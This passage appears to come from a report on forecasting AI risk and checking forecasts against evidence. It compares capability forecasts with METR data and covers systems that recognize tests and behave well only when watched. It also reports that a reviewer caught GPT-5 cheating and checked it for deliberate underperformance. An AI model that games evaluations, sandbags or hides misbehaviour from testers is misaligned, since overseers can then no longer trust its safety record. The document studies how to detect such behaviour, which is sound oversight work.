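| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 (15 to 40) | Up to 27 hours in November | Within the range |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | Up to 27 hours in November | Too high so far |

The January forecast has held up better than its replacement. The comparison isn't exact, because Cotra's March guess was for the kinds of tasks METR used at the time, and Cotra doubted that anyone could measure horizons that long. But the revision followed a single measurement whose upper bound was twelve times its lower bound. Keeping the original forecast on file protects against overreaction to new results as well as complacency.

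In November 2026 two analyses reached opposite verdicts on the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who belong to the group that published the scenario, concluded that events were five months ahead of it. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI, from which they inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, which the same conversion turns into a range of 1.2 to 2.4, so the five-month lead is very uncertain.

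In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the *AI 2027* scenario with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's task lengths were more than 110 times those inside either company. Extrapolations from METR's results were also too high, by factors of 33 and 41.

The two verdicts are based on different test statistics, so both could be right. A developer worried that AI research is accelerating itself should look at the pace of progress, while one deciding how long to leave agents unsupervised should look at the lengths of real tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on tidy ones. Naam reports that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which suggests that progress on messier tasks may no longer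 be keeping up.

Other evidence supports that suspicion. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The 27-hour figure is therefore good evidence against a seven-month doubling time on checkable software tasks, but much weaker evidence about work that requires judgment.

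### Systems that recognize tests

Forecasts based on tests rely on the system behaving the same way in real use, so they may be badly wrong if it can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a system would take a harmful action in 5% of the situations that allow one. It would have a 0.6% chance of getting through 100 tests without a harmful action, so a clean record would be strong evidence that a system is less harmful than this. But if the system recognizes 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, the chance rises to 61%. It would then take about 1,000 tests to provide the evidence that 100 seemed to provide, and no number would be enough if the system recognized every test.

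One response is to read the system's reasoning. In METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI reviewer examined GPT-5's reasoning and helped METR conclude that the system was probably not underperforming on purpose. The reviewer also caught many instances of GPT-5 cheating. METR asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading, and the answers made METR more confident. METR expected that it would take considerable work to extend this approach to more capable systems.

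An assessor can also directly test the assumption that recognizing a test doesn't change how the system behaves. In 300 of 400 tests, for example, the system might write in its reasoning that it may be in a test. It might misbehave once in those 300 tests and five times in the other 100. If the assumption were true, the chance that at least five of the six cases would fall among those 100 would be about 0.5%. This check fails if the system recognizes tests without writing that down.

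The most direct check is to compare a forecast made from tests with the record in real use. A system that behaves well only in tests will cause more incidents than forecast. That evidence arrives after release, so a developer should release in stages, beginning where an incident would do little harm.

### Scarce data and adjustable numbers

Critics could object that a developer has too few incidents for any of this to work. The hypothetical developer's limit of five serious actions over two releases would detect a fivefold increase in the true rate about 71% of the time, but a doubling only 10% of the time. A developer should publish these detection rates with its forecast, so that readers don't mistake a pass for proof that the rate has not doubled.

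People may still notice other patterns after choosing their statistics in advance. A reasonable compromise is to let these late discoveries start an investigation but never cancel a failed check. Staff can then act on an alarming pattern that nobody predicted, but they can't excuse a failure by searching for a favorable statistic. The comparison with METR's trend has a similar weakness, because anyone who makes it now already knows the result and could choose a statistic to suit it. But Kwa and colleagues published the growth rate as their main finding and gave a range of dates, which leaves little room to choose a convenient statistic.

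A more serious worry is that people can use a reserve to justify any conclusion, choosing 50% to stop a release or 1% to let it proceed. For the invented developer, the estimated risk passes the 0.5% limit when the reserve reaches about 17%. People who disagree about the exact reserve may still agree on whether it should be above 17%. The 2% risk assigned to the reserve needs the same scrutiny, because if it were 6.2%, the original 5% reserve would have put the total at the limit. The developer also committed in advance to which results would change the reserve, so it can't lower the figure just because a deadline is close.

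### When nobody can list the outcomes

Carpenter and colleagues raise the deeper objection that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when applied to advanced AI. Probability theory assigns numbers to events that someone can describe, and nobody can list all the harmful events that advanced AI could cause.

The objection is strongest against probabilities for unknown causes. But an assessor can describe an outcome without knowing what would cause it. Two examples are "an AI system causes more than $100 million of damage next year" and "at least three incidents fit no pathway on the list". People could agree afterwards on whether either had happened, so a developer can forecast both and check the forecasts. Without a complete list of causes, the developer has to base these probabilities on past records and judgment.

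Some harms may never appear as countable incidents. Bloomfield and Rushby mention unemployment, work that gets worse because people rely on mediocre AI, and growing mistrust of institutions, none of which requires a malicious user or a dramatic failure. The number of logged unauthorized actions could stay within its forecast for years while these harms grew. A check can detect them only if the assessor decides beforehand what to measure outside the company. A reserve based on past incidents gives no estimate of how large they might be.
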